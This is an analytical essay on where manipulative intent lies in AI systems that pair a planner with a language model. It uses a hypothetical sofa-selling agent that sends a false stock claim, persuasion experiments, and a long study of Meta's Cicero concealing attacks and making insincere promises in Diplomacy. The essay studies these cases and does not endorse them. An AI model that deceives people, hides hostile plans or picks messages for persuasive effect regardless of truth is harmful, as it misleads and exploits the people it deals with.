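# Manipulative intent in AI systems that pair a planner with a language model

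## What is a composite system, and what would count as manipulative intent in one?

Manipulation is influence on a person's decision that works by deceiving them, exploiting a weakness or bypassing their reasoning. Someone has manipulative intent when they use such means because of the effect those means will have. A human swindler sets the goal, makes the plan and chooses the words. A composite system is an AI system that divides this work between separate components. One component chooses what outcome to bring about, and a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) puts that goal into words. When such a system manipulates somebody, it is not obvious which component, if any, has the manipulative intent.

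In a hypothetical sales agent for a furniture shop, a planner compares the ways a chat could end and picks the goal "get this customer to buy today". A language module receives that goal and writes eight drafts. One explains the delivery terms, another offers a fabric sample, and another claims that only two of the sofas are left, although the warehouse holds four hundred. A selector, which has learned from past chats what kind of message tends to come before a sale, scores the drafts and picks the one about the two sofas. The customer reads it and buys.

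Who meant to mislead her? The planner chose among outcomes, so it never handled a sentence about stock. The language module wrote the false sentence and seven harmless ones, but it did not choose which one to send. The selector sent the false sentence only because it had the highest score, and the selector never received any stock figures. We can also suppose that the engineers neither wanted nor expected false claims. A human salesman who did all of this himself could not defend himself on any of these grounds.

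### The components and what passes between them

The planner compares possible outcomes and picks the actions or goals with the best predicted results. Some planners search by simulating many continuations of a conversation and keeping the ones that end well. Others use reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. They try options, or use a record of options that someone else tried, and learn which ones tend to earn reward.

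A planner in a dialogue system usually chooses a type of move and leaves the wording to the language model. In *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (Zeng et al., 2026), the planner chooses among 27 persuasive strategies, such as an appeal to credibility or to logic. It bases its choice on the conversation so far, to which the system can add a prediction of the other person's personality, made anew from the latest exchange. Its output is in effect a label. In *A General Highly Accurate Online Planning Method Integrating Large Language Models* (2025), which covers counselling, tutoring and appeals for charity, the chosen action fills a gap in a written instruction that also specifies the language model's role and a length of one short sentence.

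That label or instruction, which the planner passes to the language module to express, is the assigned goal. (In Cicero, a system that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, it is called an "intent", which somewhat prejudges whether the system has one.) How much the assigned goal contains makes a large difference to which component does the misleading. If the sofa planner passes on "sell today", anything misleading is added after that point. If it passes on "make her think stock is short", the planner has already done most of the misleading and the language module only finds the wording.

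The language module turns the assigned goal into a message. Many systems then add a selector, which scores or filters candidate messages and decides which one to send. The selector may be a model that outputs a single number or another language model with its own instructions. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) describes a selector of the second kind, called the "most persuasive choice agent". It judges candidates for an opening message by tone, clarity, emotional impact, word choice and call to action, but not by truth. Later in the dialogue, it also looks for coherence with the system's earlier commitments. It must keep the sentences it picks word for word, so it controls which candidate sentences reach the reader but not what they say.

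### Three common designs

A reinforcement-learning planner joined to an ordinary language model is the design nearest to the sofa shop. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2026), in *DiPS*, built one for wildfires, where an operator has to talk a reluctant resident into leaving home. Their planner chooses among several personas, each with its own style of persuasion (empathetic, directive, assertive). At turn $t$ it takes the dialogue so far, $h_t$, and picks the persona $z$ with the highest learned value:

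$$z_t = \arg\max_{z} Q(h_t, z)$$

The function $Q$ estimates how well a persona will do in the long run. Zhang and colleagues trained it on past dialogues, with a final reward of 1 if the resident agreed to evacuate and 0 otherwise. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, then receives instructions for the persona and some sample exchanges, and writes the message.

So the planner never compares messages. It gets the resident's recent remarks as a list of numbers that summarises their meaning, and it puts out a persona. Nor does its reward depend on truth. A language model decided from the transcript whether the resident had agreed, which means that a promise of a van that nobody sends could earn as much as an honest one. (In the trials with people, Zhang and colleagues did find that the operators produced plausible language without concrete commitments behind it. But this tended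 to lose them the resident.)

The planner's contribution is less clear than the design suggests. In the improved simulation, the full system succeeded in 92% of dialogues, compared with 88% for the same language model without a planner and 51% for a fixed persona that did not suit the resident. When human volunteers played the residents, the results totaled 44 successes in 54 conversations with the planner and 42 in 54 without it. The choice of persona clearly affects results with simulated residents, but the evidence that it affects people is weak. This matters for how much of any manipulation could be attributed to the planner. *PersuaRL* (2026) describes a related system for a commercial task, in which reinforcement learning selects and coordinates several expert modules to sell motor insurance.

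Another design optimises after the text is written. The language model has the goal in its instructions and writes several drafts, which a value model (a model that predicts how well an output will do) then ranks. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this design in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, where British adults discussed political issues with a chatbot. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the other person's opinion. In live conversations, the system generated 12 candidate replies per turn, or 20 in a later study, and sent the one with the largest predicted shift. With open-source Llama models, this raised the average persuasive effect by 2.32 percentage points, but the share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 points. With models that commercial developers had already trained heavily, the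 persuasive gain was only 0.63 points, perhaps because their drafts are more alike and the value model has less to choose from.

A selector like this picks words for their predicted effect on a particular person, which makes it an obvious candidate for manipulative intent. But the drop in accuracy is more likely to come from the selector favouring drafts crammed with claims, which contain more mistakes, than from its having learned that lies work. Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that lying does not help. When they told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become more persuasive; the estimated effect was slightly negative and not statistically significant. Across all their conditions, persuasion rose with the number of factual claims, and after they controlled for that number, false claims gave no detectable extra advantage.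 In the sofa shop, by contrast, the false claim itself persuades the customer.

In the remaining design, one language model instructs another. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) had a version of Claude, the company's language model, run a small office shop. In the second phase, the shopkeeper, "Claudius", was given a manager, "Seymour Cash", which set it written targets such as "you must sell 100 items this week". Claudius dealt with the customers and reported to Seymour Cash over a chat channel. Both ran on the same underlying model.

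Here the manager sets the goal in plain English and could just as well have written the sales messages itself. So its innocence can't be defended on the grounds that a planner deals only in numbers or labels and couldn't have understood what a misleading sentence is. But the manager had only limited control over the shopkeeper's dealings. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, yet it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and Anthropic suspects that the shop began to make money in spite of the manager. Most of the manipulation also came from staff, who talked the shopkeeper into bad deals.

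### What counts as manipulation

Whether the sofa message is manipulation, and whether intent has to come into it at all, depends on whose definition one uses.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Targeting is deliberate, and another statement of Susser and colleagues' view, quoted in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023), includes the word "intentionally". On this account, the sofa message counts as manipulation only if something in or behind the system was aiming at the customer's fear of missing out.

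The philosopher Marcia Baron has a less demanding account. As Carroll and colleagues report her view, a manipulator need not be aware of any intent to manipulate, and need only intend some aim and be reckless about how to achieve it. This fits the sofa shop better, because both the aim ("buy today") and the lack of care are easy to see. But Baron's account describes one person who has both. In the sofa shop, the aim belongs to the planner and the careless choice of means happened in the selector, so someone has to decide whether the account still applies when the two are split between components.

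Other accounts of manipulation do not rely on intent. According to Carroll and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues avoid the notion entirely in their work on language agents. They ask instead whether the human's response benefits the agent, and whether the influence bypassed the person's deliberation, left them in a faulty state of mind or had repercussions for them. Kenton and colleagues concede that these criteria are broad and might include a story that plays on the emotions.

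Only the later work of the Delft philosopher Michael Klenk belongs in this group. His *(Online) Manipulation* argues that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether that method reveals to the person any reasons they may have for doing so. Only the choice of method is careless. The manipulator must still aim for the outcome, so the definition requires more intent than the phrase "careless influence" suggests. It also means that a parent who gets a small child into a coat by whatever works is manipulating the child. Klenk accepts this because he doesn't think manipulation is wrong by definition.

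In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) recasts the account as an "indifference view" that no longer requires an aim, since a system's function now counts as a purpose. A recommender system that serves up the next video has the function of keeping people watching, whatever its designers intended, and it doesn't choose the video in order to show people reasons to watch. On this view, that is enough for manipulation. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024), a companion essay, lists as an advantage that the same account can cover individuals, groups and automated systems. Klenk admits that keeping the view from classing all generative AI as manipulative is a challenge.

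The sofa message counts as manipulation on the indifference view, and probably on the account of Kenton and colleagues as well. Neither classification depends on intent, so one can say that the system manipulated the customer without knowing whether anything in it intended to. This is useful because one can then conclude that nothing intended it without denying that she was manipulated.

A separate dispute is whether manipulation must be covert. Klenk argues, against Susser and colleagues, that it can be open. A father who tells his adult daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she travels to New York may be manipulating her openly. Klenk also argues, without relying on examples, that if influence must stay hidden to count as manipulation, a victim who sees through it makes the manipulation disappear, when what decides the matter should be the manipulator's side of the exchange.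 Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), who wanted lawmakers to spell out the draft Act's phrase "purposefully manipulative" in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, also raise guilt trips and conclude that covertness is a good proxy that sometimes misleads. Klenk's point applies to the sofa shop too. If the customer checks the stock on her phone before paying, that doesn't change what the sales agent did or any intent behind it.

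### Four axes

Carroll and colleagues set out four axes along which notions of manipulation by AI systems differ: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They do not choose between the definitions.

A system has an incentive for some behaviour if the behaviour raises its reward in training. Carroll and colleagues make this more precise with causal influence diagrams, graphs whose nodes are the system's decisions, the relevant variables in the world and the training reward. The system has an incentive to control a variable if a path leads from its decision to the reward through that variable. In the sofa shop, a path leads from the message, through the customer's belief about stock, to the sale. The system may still never use this path, because it lacks the data or training to do so. The diagram can also be hard to draw for a real system, since it is often unclear what the nodes should be.

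The intent axis is meant to identify systems that reliably act on such incentives. On their definition, a system has intent to perform a behaviour if one can understand it as "engaging in a reasoning or planning process" about how the behaviour affects some objective. They say this is not a claim about moral status and does not excuse designers. The definition is meant to exclude accidents. A system that is still exploring might send the sofa message once, at random, and be rewarded for it. Although the incentive exists and the message is covert and harmful, it seems wrong to call that single message manipulation. There is no agreed way to measure intent in this sense, though several formal definitions exist.

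Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. It is unsettled whether they must be unaware of the decision procedure, the training, or the fact that a system is at work at all. Harm is even harder to define. We can compare how the person fares with how they would have fared without the influence, but people change anyway, and which changes count as harmful is a question of values. Some researchers avoid defining harm by counting all intentional influence as manipulative, but that would include a tutoring program that arranges exercises so that pupils learn more.

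Carroll and colleagues treat the AI system as a single thing. Two of their axes, covertness and harm, describe what happened to the customer. In a composite system, these are the same whichever component was responsible, so they don't help locate the intent. Incentives, however, can differ between components. The sofa shop's selector was trained on sales, which gave it an incentive to favour messages that make stock look short. The language module may have come off the shelf, with no sales in its training. But it learned from human writing, which Carroll and colleagues point out contains plenty of manipulation to imitate. A component can therefore produce manipulative sentences without any incentive to manipulate the person who reads them.

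### The elements of manipulative intent

Manipulative intent in a human being has four elements. The manipulator has an aim concerning another person's decision, such as getting her to buy a sofa. He has some model, however crude, of how a message changes that person, such as the belief that people hurry when they think something is running out. He chooses the message because of that effect, unlike someone who blurts out a falsehood. And he either knows that the means are improper or does not care. In a person these elements occur together so regularly that nobody asks where each one is located. The three designs distribute them differently. The table shows only where each element would have to be if the system did manipulate somebody. None of the real systems in it had the task of deceiving anyone, except in the one condition where Hackenburg and colleagues asked for fabricated information.

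| Element | Zhang and colleagues: planner picks a persona | Hackenburg and colleagues: value model ranks drafts | Anthropic: one model instructs another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim concerning a person's decision or opinion | Planner, through its reward; the language model's instructions repeat it | The instructions to the drafting model; the selector's score stands for the same thing | Manager sets it, shopkeeper takes it over |
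| Model of how a message changes the person | Planner, for whole personas only; for sentences, at most the language model | Selector, for each finished draft | Either |
| Choice of the message because of its effect | Split: persona by the planner, wording by the language model | Selector | Shopkeeper |
| Knowledge of the improper means, or indifference to them | No term for truth in the planner's reward; the language model may be able to tell that a sentence is false | No term for truth in the selector's score; the drafting model may be able to tell | Either |

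The evacuation system is the difficult case because of how it divides the work. The planner picks a persona for its effect on the resident, but a persona alone does not deceive anyone. The language model then picks the words, possibly only because they suit the persona. If the message contains a false sentence, it is unclear whether the system chose that sentence for its effect. One could say it did, since the planner chose the persona for its effect and the persona led to the sentence. One could also say it did not, because the planner would have made the same choice whether the sentence was true or false. The answer matters a good deal, and the table is not enough to settle it.

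There is no such gap in a system that uses a value model to choose among drafts. The selector compares finished sentences by their predicted effect on a person. This is planning applied to words, so most arguments for or against a planner's having intent also apply to the selector. It lacks only the stronger form of the last element, since it may have no representation of truth to ignore if its score reflects only predicted persuasion.

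Lawyers and philosophers distinguish several grades of that last element. An agent has direct intent to mislead when it aims to produce a false belief, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. The false belief is a foreseen side-effect when the agent expects it but has no use for it and would act the same way if it didn't occur. An agent is reckless when it is aware of a serious risk of misleading people and goes ahead anyway.

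A salesman who invents a shortage to make a customer hurry has direct intent, even if he would have been glad to sell the sofa honestly. One who adds half-remembered figures to his pitch because customers like figures, and expects some of them to be wrong, misleads as a foreseen side-effect. The pattern in the persuasion experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues resembles the second case, except that nothing in their results shows that any component foresaw the errors. Recklessness also requires awareness, if only of a risk, but indifference in Klenk's sense does not. This difference matters more for machines than for people, because a salesman who never considers whether his claims are true still knows they might be false. A selector that outputs one number may lack even that awareness, which would make it indifferent in Klenk's sense but not reckless in the ordinary sense. A language model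 that can state the warehouse's figures when asked, but writes "only two left" anyway, is harder to excuse.

There are four possible answers to the question of what has the manipulative intent. The first is the planner, because it has the aim and the rest of the system carries it out. The second is the language module, because only that module grasps what the sentence means and that it is false. The third is the whole system, because all the elements of intent are present and connected in the right way. On this view, their being in separate components should matter no more than the fact that a person's wishes and vocabulary depend on different parts of the brain. The fourth is that nothing in the system has it. On this view, the sofa shop contains only a target, some text and a score, and talk of intent is a convenient way of describing a machine that sells sofas. Any actual intent to manipulate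 would have to belong to the people who built the system, and they may not have had it either.

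## What did each part of Cicero do when the system misled a player?

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players, each in charge of a European power on the eve of the First World War, compete for 34 supply centres. A player who gets 18 wins outright. Units that contest a region with equal support block each other, so players need help from other players' units to advance. Before each turn, players negotiate privately in pairs, and then everyone submits orders simultaneously. No agreement is binding, and Meta AI's *AI GAMEPLAY*, a summary of the rules, notes that players can misrepresent their plans and double-deal. That the game allows deception affects how wrong it is to mislead a player, but not which part of Cicero did the misleading.

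In November 2022, Meta announced Cicero, a composite system that plays Diplomacy in ordinary English. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that Cicero played 40 games in an online league and scored an average of 25.8%, against 12.4% for its 82 opponents. The website carried a general notice about AI research, but Meta told the players only afterwards that they had faced an AI. Meta therefore caused one false belief that many of them presumably held, that all their opponents were human.

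### From the board to a message

In an example from Bakhtin and colleagues, Cicero plays Austria and has asked Italy to support its move into Bohemia. Italy asks for support into Bulgaria in return. Cicero answers, "Sure thing! I have ordered SER to support GRE to BUL", meaning that its unit in Serbia will support Italy's move from Greece to Bulgaria.

Before Cicero writes anything, it predicts what all the players will do. A model trained on human games uses the board and the conversation to assign a probability to each possible set of orders. This prediction is called the anchor policy, and relying on it alone would make Cicero easy to fool. Meta AI's announcement, *CICERO* (2022), gives the example of an opponent who writes that he is glad Cicero agreed to leave Paris. In human games such messages follow real agreements, so a system that only imitated people might leave Paris without having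 agreed to anything.

The planner therefore corrects the predictions by assuming that each player also tries to do well. For player $i$, it looks for a policy $\pi_i$ (a probability for each possible set of orders) that maximises

$$U_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}) = u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{KL}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i)$$

Here $u_i$ is the player's expected result given what the others do, $\tau_i$ is the anchor policy, and $D_{KL}$ measures how far the new policy is from the anchor. The planner predicts that players will act as people usually do after such a conversation when $\lambda$ is large, and for their own advantage when it is small. Meta trained the value function behind $u_i$ by having the system play against itself without dialogue.

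Cicero's own orders come from a similar formula, with $\lambda = 0.003$:

$$a_i = \arg\max_{a}\; u_i(a,\pi_{-i}) + \lambda \log \tau_i(a)$$

The second term ties Cicero's moves only weakly to what it has said, by favouring orders that a person would be likely to give after the same conversation. Suppose that a person who had promised Italy support would be ten times as likely to give it as to attack. The term then lowers the score of attacking, relative to supporting, by $0.003 \times \ln 10$, or about 0.007 points, on a scale where an outright win is worth 1 and the average player gets about 0.14. Cicero still attacks if attacking gains more than that. The term also doesn't specifically favour honesty, because the anchor policy imitates people, who break promises in Diplomacy too.

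Cicero's chosen orders, together with a set of orders for Italy, make up the assigned goal. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters writes candidate messages to fit that goal, filters reject some, and Cicero sends Italy one of the rest. Cicero then repeats the process, recomputing its plans every time it sends or receives a message. At the end of the turn, it plays the most recent plan.

### Where the assigned goal comes from

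An assigned goal in Cicero is a list of orders for two players, covering this turn and a short way ahead. Parts of the list come from different sources, and the answer to who misled whom largely depends on those sources.

The goal assigned to a message contains the orders that the planner has just chosen for Cicero's current turn. If the planner has chosen to attack Italy, the goal for a message to Italy includes the attack, not a cover story. Bakhtin and colleagues say that this choice maximises Cicero's honesty and its ability to coordinate, at the risk of revealing an attack to its victim.

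*Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) explains that Cicero considers only orders for the recipient that are reasonably likely, meaning at least a tenth as likely as the likeliest ones. They must be this likely according to both the planner's prediction of the recipient and a model of what people tend to propose in such conversations. From these, Cicero picks the set with the best expected result for itself, so Italy's half of the assigned goal is the plausible Italian move that suits Cicero best. The planner therefore has a very explicit aim concerning another person's decision, which is one of the elements of manipulative intent. This is not improper so far, since any negotiator proposes what suits him.

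To save time, Meta used a model that imitates human players, rather than the planner, to predict orders for later turns based on the current turn's orders. So when Cicero writes about next year, the language module describes what a person in that position might plan, and no component has compared that plan with any other or decided to carry it out.

### How the language module learned to follow the goal

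Meta trained the language module on nearly 13 million messages from 40,408 human games. To make the module follow assigned goals, Meta had to label each message with the orders it was about. The orders that players actually gave would be the wrong label whenever the writer had lied or later changed plans, so Meta trained a separate model to infer the orders from the conversation, and tried to keep lies out of that model's training data. For each turn, a crude lie detector estimated how likely someone was to open the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". Meta removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores and treated the rest as "truthful".

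The resulting labels matched the content of the messages 97% of the time on a small test set that the researchers labelled by hand, compared with 77% for a simpler method. These figures measure how often a label fits the words of a message, not how honest Cicero was. If a player wrote "I'll stay out of Belgium" and then invaded it, the label would ideally say that he stays out of Belgium. The researchers trained the labelling model on the "truthful" subset, but they trained the language module on the human messages generally, including the lies.

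The language module, then, learned to put into words whatever orders it receives. It would presumably have worded a false plan in the same way if the planner had supplied one. Any honesty Cicero has about the current turn comes from Meta's decision to give the module the real plan.

The module doesn't always follow the plan either. Two expert players who co-wrote the paper rated unfiltered messages in 126 situations and found 93% of them consistent with the plan, compared with 83% for a version without assigned goals. Control is probably weakest when the plan is hostile. People who are about to attack someone rarely tell the victim, and Bakhtin and colleagues note that hostile assigned goals sometimes took the module outside the range of its training.

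### What the filters hold back

Cicero's selector is a series of filters. Sixteen classifiers screen for nonsense, and they rejected 53% of draft messages in tournament games. Two other filters are relevant to manipulation.

The correspondence filter checks draft messages against Cicero's plan. A model estimates from the conversation how probable Cicero's planned orders are, with and without the draft, and the filter rejects the draft if including it lowers that probability by more than 0.005. A message that makes the real plan look less likely may well be a lie about it, so the filter tends to make Cicero's messages more honest. In a set of 1,013 messages, it caught 65% of the mismatches between message and plan, but there were only 20 mismatches.

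The value filter screens messages by their predicted effect on the recipient. The system drafts eight messages and predicts how the recipient would play after reading each one. It then calculates Cicero's expected result from carrying out its plan against that play, assuming the recipient doesn't know the plan. If the results for the best and worst drafts differ by at least 0.007 points, or by a factor of at least 1.1, the filter drops the bottom three and the system picks at random among the other five. Meta set these thresholds so that the filter would drop drafts about 15% of the time. Brown and colleagues compare the situation to rock-paper-scissors, where nobody should honestly announce that they are about to play rock.

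They also say that the two filters choose messages that "reinforce the partner's perception" that Cicero will act as planned and that influence the partner's play to Cicero's benefit, which is close to a definition of strategic speech.

When Cicero plans to cooperate, the same message can pass both the correspondence filter and the value filter. When it plans an attack, a denial may fail the correspondence filter because it makes the attack look less likely, while an honest warning may fail the value filter because it lets the victim defend. A message that doesn't mention the attack has the best chance of passing both. Cicero can talk about another border, ask a question or just be friendly.

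*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, a paper on deception and theory of mind, cites Cicero as a case where hiding information emerged without an explicit model of the opponent. But the value filter predicts the recipient's play separately for each draft, which is an explicit model of the opponent in any ordinary sense, and Meta deliberately designed Cicero to hide information.

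Cicero's silences also come from how it times its messages. A scheduler decides when to write and to whom by imitating human timing, without access to the plan. Meta then added a rule that makes Cicero write to a player whenever its initial plan for the turn involves cooperating with them, but there is no such rule for attacks. For the first two years of a game, Cicero tries to write to everybody at the start of each turn. After that, a player it plans to attack may therefore hear less from it, even though no component withholds messages to conceal anything.

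### Four routes to a misled player

A player could form a false belief about Cicero's moves in at least four ways: the plan changed, the promise only imitated human promises, the system withheld its plan, or the language module made a mistake. The table shows where in the system the elements of manipulative intent were in each case.

| Route | Aim concerning the player's decision | Model of the message's effect | Choice of the message for that effect | Improper means, known or ignored |
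|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed plan | Planner | Planner and value filter | For cooperation, not for the later betrayal | Ignored: no component checks whether old messages are still true |
| Imitated promise | Planner, for the current turn only | Value filter, for the current turn only | Only where the value filter favours the draft | Ignored: no component has a plan to keep the promise |
| Withheld plan | Planner | Value filter | Value filter | Concealment is deliberate on Meta's part; whether it is improper is open to dispute |
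| Plain error | None that explains the error | None that explains the error | None, unless the value filter happens to favour the draft | Filters try to remove errors but miss some |

Suppose Cicero tells Italy about the support from Serbia while it still plans to give it. Russia then writes with a better offer, the planner recomputes, and the Serbian unit does something else. Nothing in the system is designed to send Italy a correction. The message was honest when Cicero sent it, but the promise remains in the conversation from which the planner predicts Italy's move. If Italy's trust in Austria makes it likely to leave Trieste's border unguarded, the planner can respond to the unguarded border and so exploit a belief that the honest message produced.

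A human player who saw this and kept quiet would be manipulating Italy from then on, even if he had meant everything he said earlier. It is harder to say whether the planner "sees" it. Its prediction accounts for how the promise affects Italy, but it does not separately represent the fact that Italy now believes something false. I would not want to base a charge of manipulative intent on the prediction alone.

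Cicero is insincere in a different way when it promises Italy help against Turkey next year. A person who makes a promise without planning to keep it is insincere, even if he doesn't plan to break it either. Cicero's planner did not plan as far as next year, and the language module only worded the orders it received. But the value filter may still favour the draft containing the promise if it makes Italy more helpful this turn. The system would then be selecting a sentence for its effect, with no plan to keep the promise, much as the sofa shop's selector did.

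Withholding the plan is the strongest candidate for manipulation. The planner has chosen an attack, the value filter predicts that a warned victim would defend, and the filter drops the warning for that reason. The system therefore has an aim, a prediction of the message's effect and a choice based on that prediction, all connected as Meta intended. It is less clear that the means were improper, because keeping quiet about an attack is ordinary play in Diplomacy. Under a definition that requires deception, withholding the plan counts as manipulation only if the rest of the message encourages the victim to draw the wrong conclusion, as a friendly chat just before an invasion probably does.

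Some of Cicero's messages were plain errors. In an example from Meta AI's announcement, Cicero, playing Austria, contradicts its own earlier message asking Italy to move to Venice. Such a message can badly mislead Italy even though it serves no plan.

### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues claim to have reached human-level play while controlling Cicero's dialogue so that it was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". In December 2022, members of the team answered questions on Reddit under the name MetaAI_Official. One wrote that Cicero may change its mind about its moves but does not intentionally lie to mislead opponents. Andrew Goff, a co-author, added that it only ever "lied" by accident, by sending messages it meant at the time and then changing its plan.

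In the survey *AI Deception* (2023, published in the journal *Patterns* in 2024), Park, Goldstein and colleagues examined Meta's game transcripts and concluded that Cicero was "an expert liar". Their main example is a game in which Cicero played France. Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to defend England if anyone invaded those waters. Once England believed the promise, Cicero told Germany that the two of them could now attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception and argue that a change of mind cannot explain it, because Cicero made its alliance with England only after planning the betrayal with Germany.

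The argument rules out a single change of mind, in which Cicero befriended England in good faith and turned on it later, but it doesn't rule out several changes. Cicero recomputes its plans with every message, so it could have planned the attack while talking to Germany, dropped it while talking to England and then taken it up again. The attack may also have been meant for a later turn, in which case the model that imitates people supplied that part of the assigned goal. Or the attack may have been in the assigned goal throughout, and the language module wrote a reassurance anyway, as people about to attack tend to do. The order of the messages fits all three explanations, so telling them apart would require knowing the assigned goal behind each message.

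The condition "if anyone invades" in the pledge can only have come from the language module, because an assigned goal is a list of orders and cannot include conditions. Park and colleagues write elsewhere that Cicero planned in advance "to build a fake alliance", which overstates what the planner could do. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, Cicero reasoned about dialogue purely in terms of the current turn's actions and did not model how its messages would affect a relationship over the rest of the game. It therefore could not have planned to gain England's trust one year in order to betray it the next.

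But Goff's defence that Cicero "meant" its messages goes too far as well. It fairly describes what Cicero wrote about its own current orders, errors aside, but not its promises about later turns, which no component had adopted as a plan. It also leaves out the value filter, which Meta built to stop hostile plans from leaking.

The other excerpts are weaker evidence of intent. As France, Cicero agreed with England on a demilitarised zone and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England. A change of plan would explain this. As Austria, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia and, when the player asked why, replied that it had expected Russia to attack first. This reply is weak evidence of why Cicero attacked, because the assigned goals contain no reasons and Bakhtin and colleagues list Cicero's explanations of its own actions among the things they could not properly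 control.

In the best-known excerpt, a player asked Cicero where it had been after its servers were down for ten minutes, and it answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues call this a bald-faced lie and suggest that it may have increased the player's trust. Brown and colleagues describe how the language module imitated human players, who chat about their personal lives, and this explains the answer more simply. Meta blocked roughly 100 words and phrases to suppress such inventions, but this one seems to have got through.

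Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Park and colleagues define deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, and say this doesn't require a system to have beliefs or goals. Cicero may well deceive people in that sense just by changing its plans. But the word "premeditated" and the claim that Cicero "never intended to keep" its commitment are about intention, so they need evidence that the definition was designed not to require. Meta's statements on Reddit came eight months before the preprint, and the company does not appear to have replied to the North Sea case directly.

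*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) takes a position between the two. It accepts that Meta engineered Cicero towards honesty, but classes the system as deceptive because of what it led players to accept. It also says that deception was neither a design goal nor an anticipated outcome. That claim is reasonable for false statements but not for concealment, because the same passage says Cicero's method included "value-based filtering to conceal hostile plans". Meta had also considered manipulation. Brown and colleagues warn that a conversational agent may learn to nudge its partner towards an objective, but they are reassured that Cicero's objectives are limited to plans in a board game.

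### How often Cicero broke its word

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to measure whether Cicero misled people more than people mislead each other, which a few excerpts can't show. They ran 24 games, each with two to four people and Cicero in the remaining seats. People filled 69 player slots in all, and everyone knew beforehand that a computer was playing. The human players entered their intended moves before negotiations began, marked their own messages as truthful or not, and marked the messages they received that they thought were lies. Cicero won 20 of the games.

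Players judged 14.4% of Cicero's messages to be lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other humans. These figures are better evidence that players distrusted Cicero than that it lied, because players were looking for a bot, could identify it fairly reliably by the end of a game, and were very poor at spotting lies. Of the 2,276 messages between humans, the senders marked 45 as lies, and the recipients correctly identified five of these. Players marked 273 of their own messages to Cicero as lies.

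Wongkamjan and colleagues measured broken commitments with a program that extracts the promised moves from a message and compares them with the orders the player finally gave. Cicero broke commitments it made in 0.76% of its messages to humans (53 of 6,960). Humans broke commitments they made in 1.2% of their messages to Cicero and 1.5% of their messages to each other.

The program's precision was 0.51, so about half of the broken commitments it flagged were false alarms, and it missed more than a quarter of the real ones. The rates are therefore unreliable, but the ranking is somewhat safer. In the sample that an expert checked, false alarms came to about 0.4% of messages, and if that rate is similar for Cicero and for people, subtracting it leaves the humans even further ahead. The program also can't detect lies about relationships, such as a false offer of alliance, which Wongkamjan and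 colleagues say are common among humans.

They counted an unannounced change of plan as deception even where there may have been no deceptive intent, because it alters the listener's beliefs and affects their decisions. This makes sense for measuring how often players were misled, but it means that Cicero's 0.76% combines the changed plans that Goff considers innocent with errors by the language module and any real treachery. The figure also omits withheld plans, where the case for manipulative intent is strongest, because a player who says nothing about an attack has made no commitment to break.

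Cicero was also less persuasive than humans. Both attempted persuasion in about 8% of their messages, but Cicero succeeded with humans 10.9% of the time, while humans succeeded with each other 21.1% of the time. Talking may not have contributed much to Cicero's victories. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games between copies of Cicero with different communication abilities. The best form of communication was worth about 0.2 more supply centres than sending random messages, a difference not distinguishable from zero, whereas playing France was worth 2.8 more than playing Russia. No people played in these games, and people may respond to messages differently. Still, the results cast some doubt on Park and colleagues' suggestion that repeated deception helped Cicero win the North Sea game by a large margin.

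### Later Diplomacy agents

Several projects from 2025 drop Cicero's division of labour and let a language model do the planner's work. *DipLLM* fine-tunes a language model to make the strategic decisions. *Democratizing Diplomacy* provides software that lets any large language model play the full game, including negotiation. When one model both chooses the moves and writes the messages, no planner passes a list of orders to a language module, so the designers can no longer secure honesty by controlling what is on that list.

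Prompts can take over some of that role. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) cites earlier findings that prompts can turn a model's negotiating from cooperative to adversarial without retraining. It also criticizes much of the work on such agents for focusing on who wins and neglecting what the agents say during play.

*SPIN-Bench* (2025) tested both planning and social reasoning. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 played markedly worse when it had to negotiate as well as move, while some other models played about as well or slightly better. Cicero's planner used conversation as evidence of what people would do and could reject proposals with a low expected value, which may have kept negotiation from hurting its play.

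*SPIN-Bench* also had a language model rate 1,864 messages, and for every model tested, more than 98% of messages matched the player's stated objectives. This is close to the 97% for Cicero's training labels, but neither figure measures honesty towards the other players. A model would score well if it stated that it aimed to lull Italy before an attack and then sent Italy a friendly message.

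## Can a causal test show which component has the intention?

Cicero's value filter seems to drop an honest warning because a warned victim would defend its border. A thought experiment can test this. Suppose the victim were certain to leave the border open whatever Cicero wrote. All eight drafts would then have the same expected result, and the filter would drop none of them. Keeping the border open was therefore probably the filter's reason for dropping the warning.

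Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) build a definition of intention on this idea in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. The definition suits composite systems because an experimenter can apply it to each component without first deciding whether any of them has a mind.

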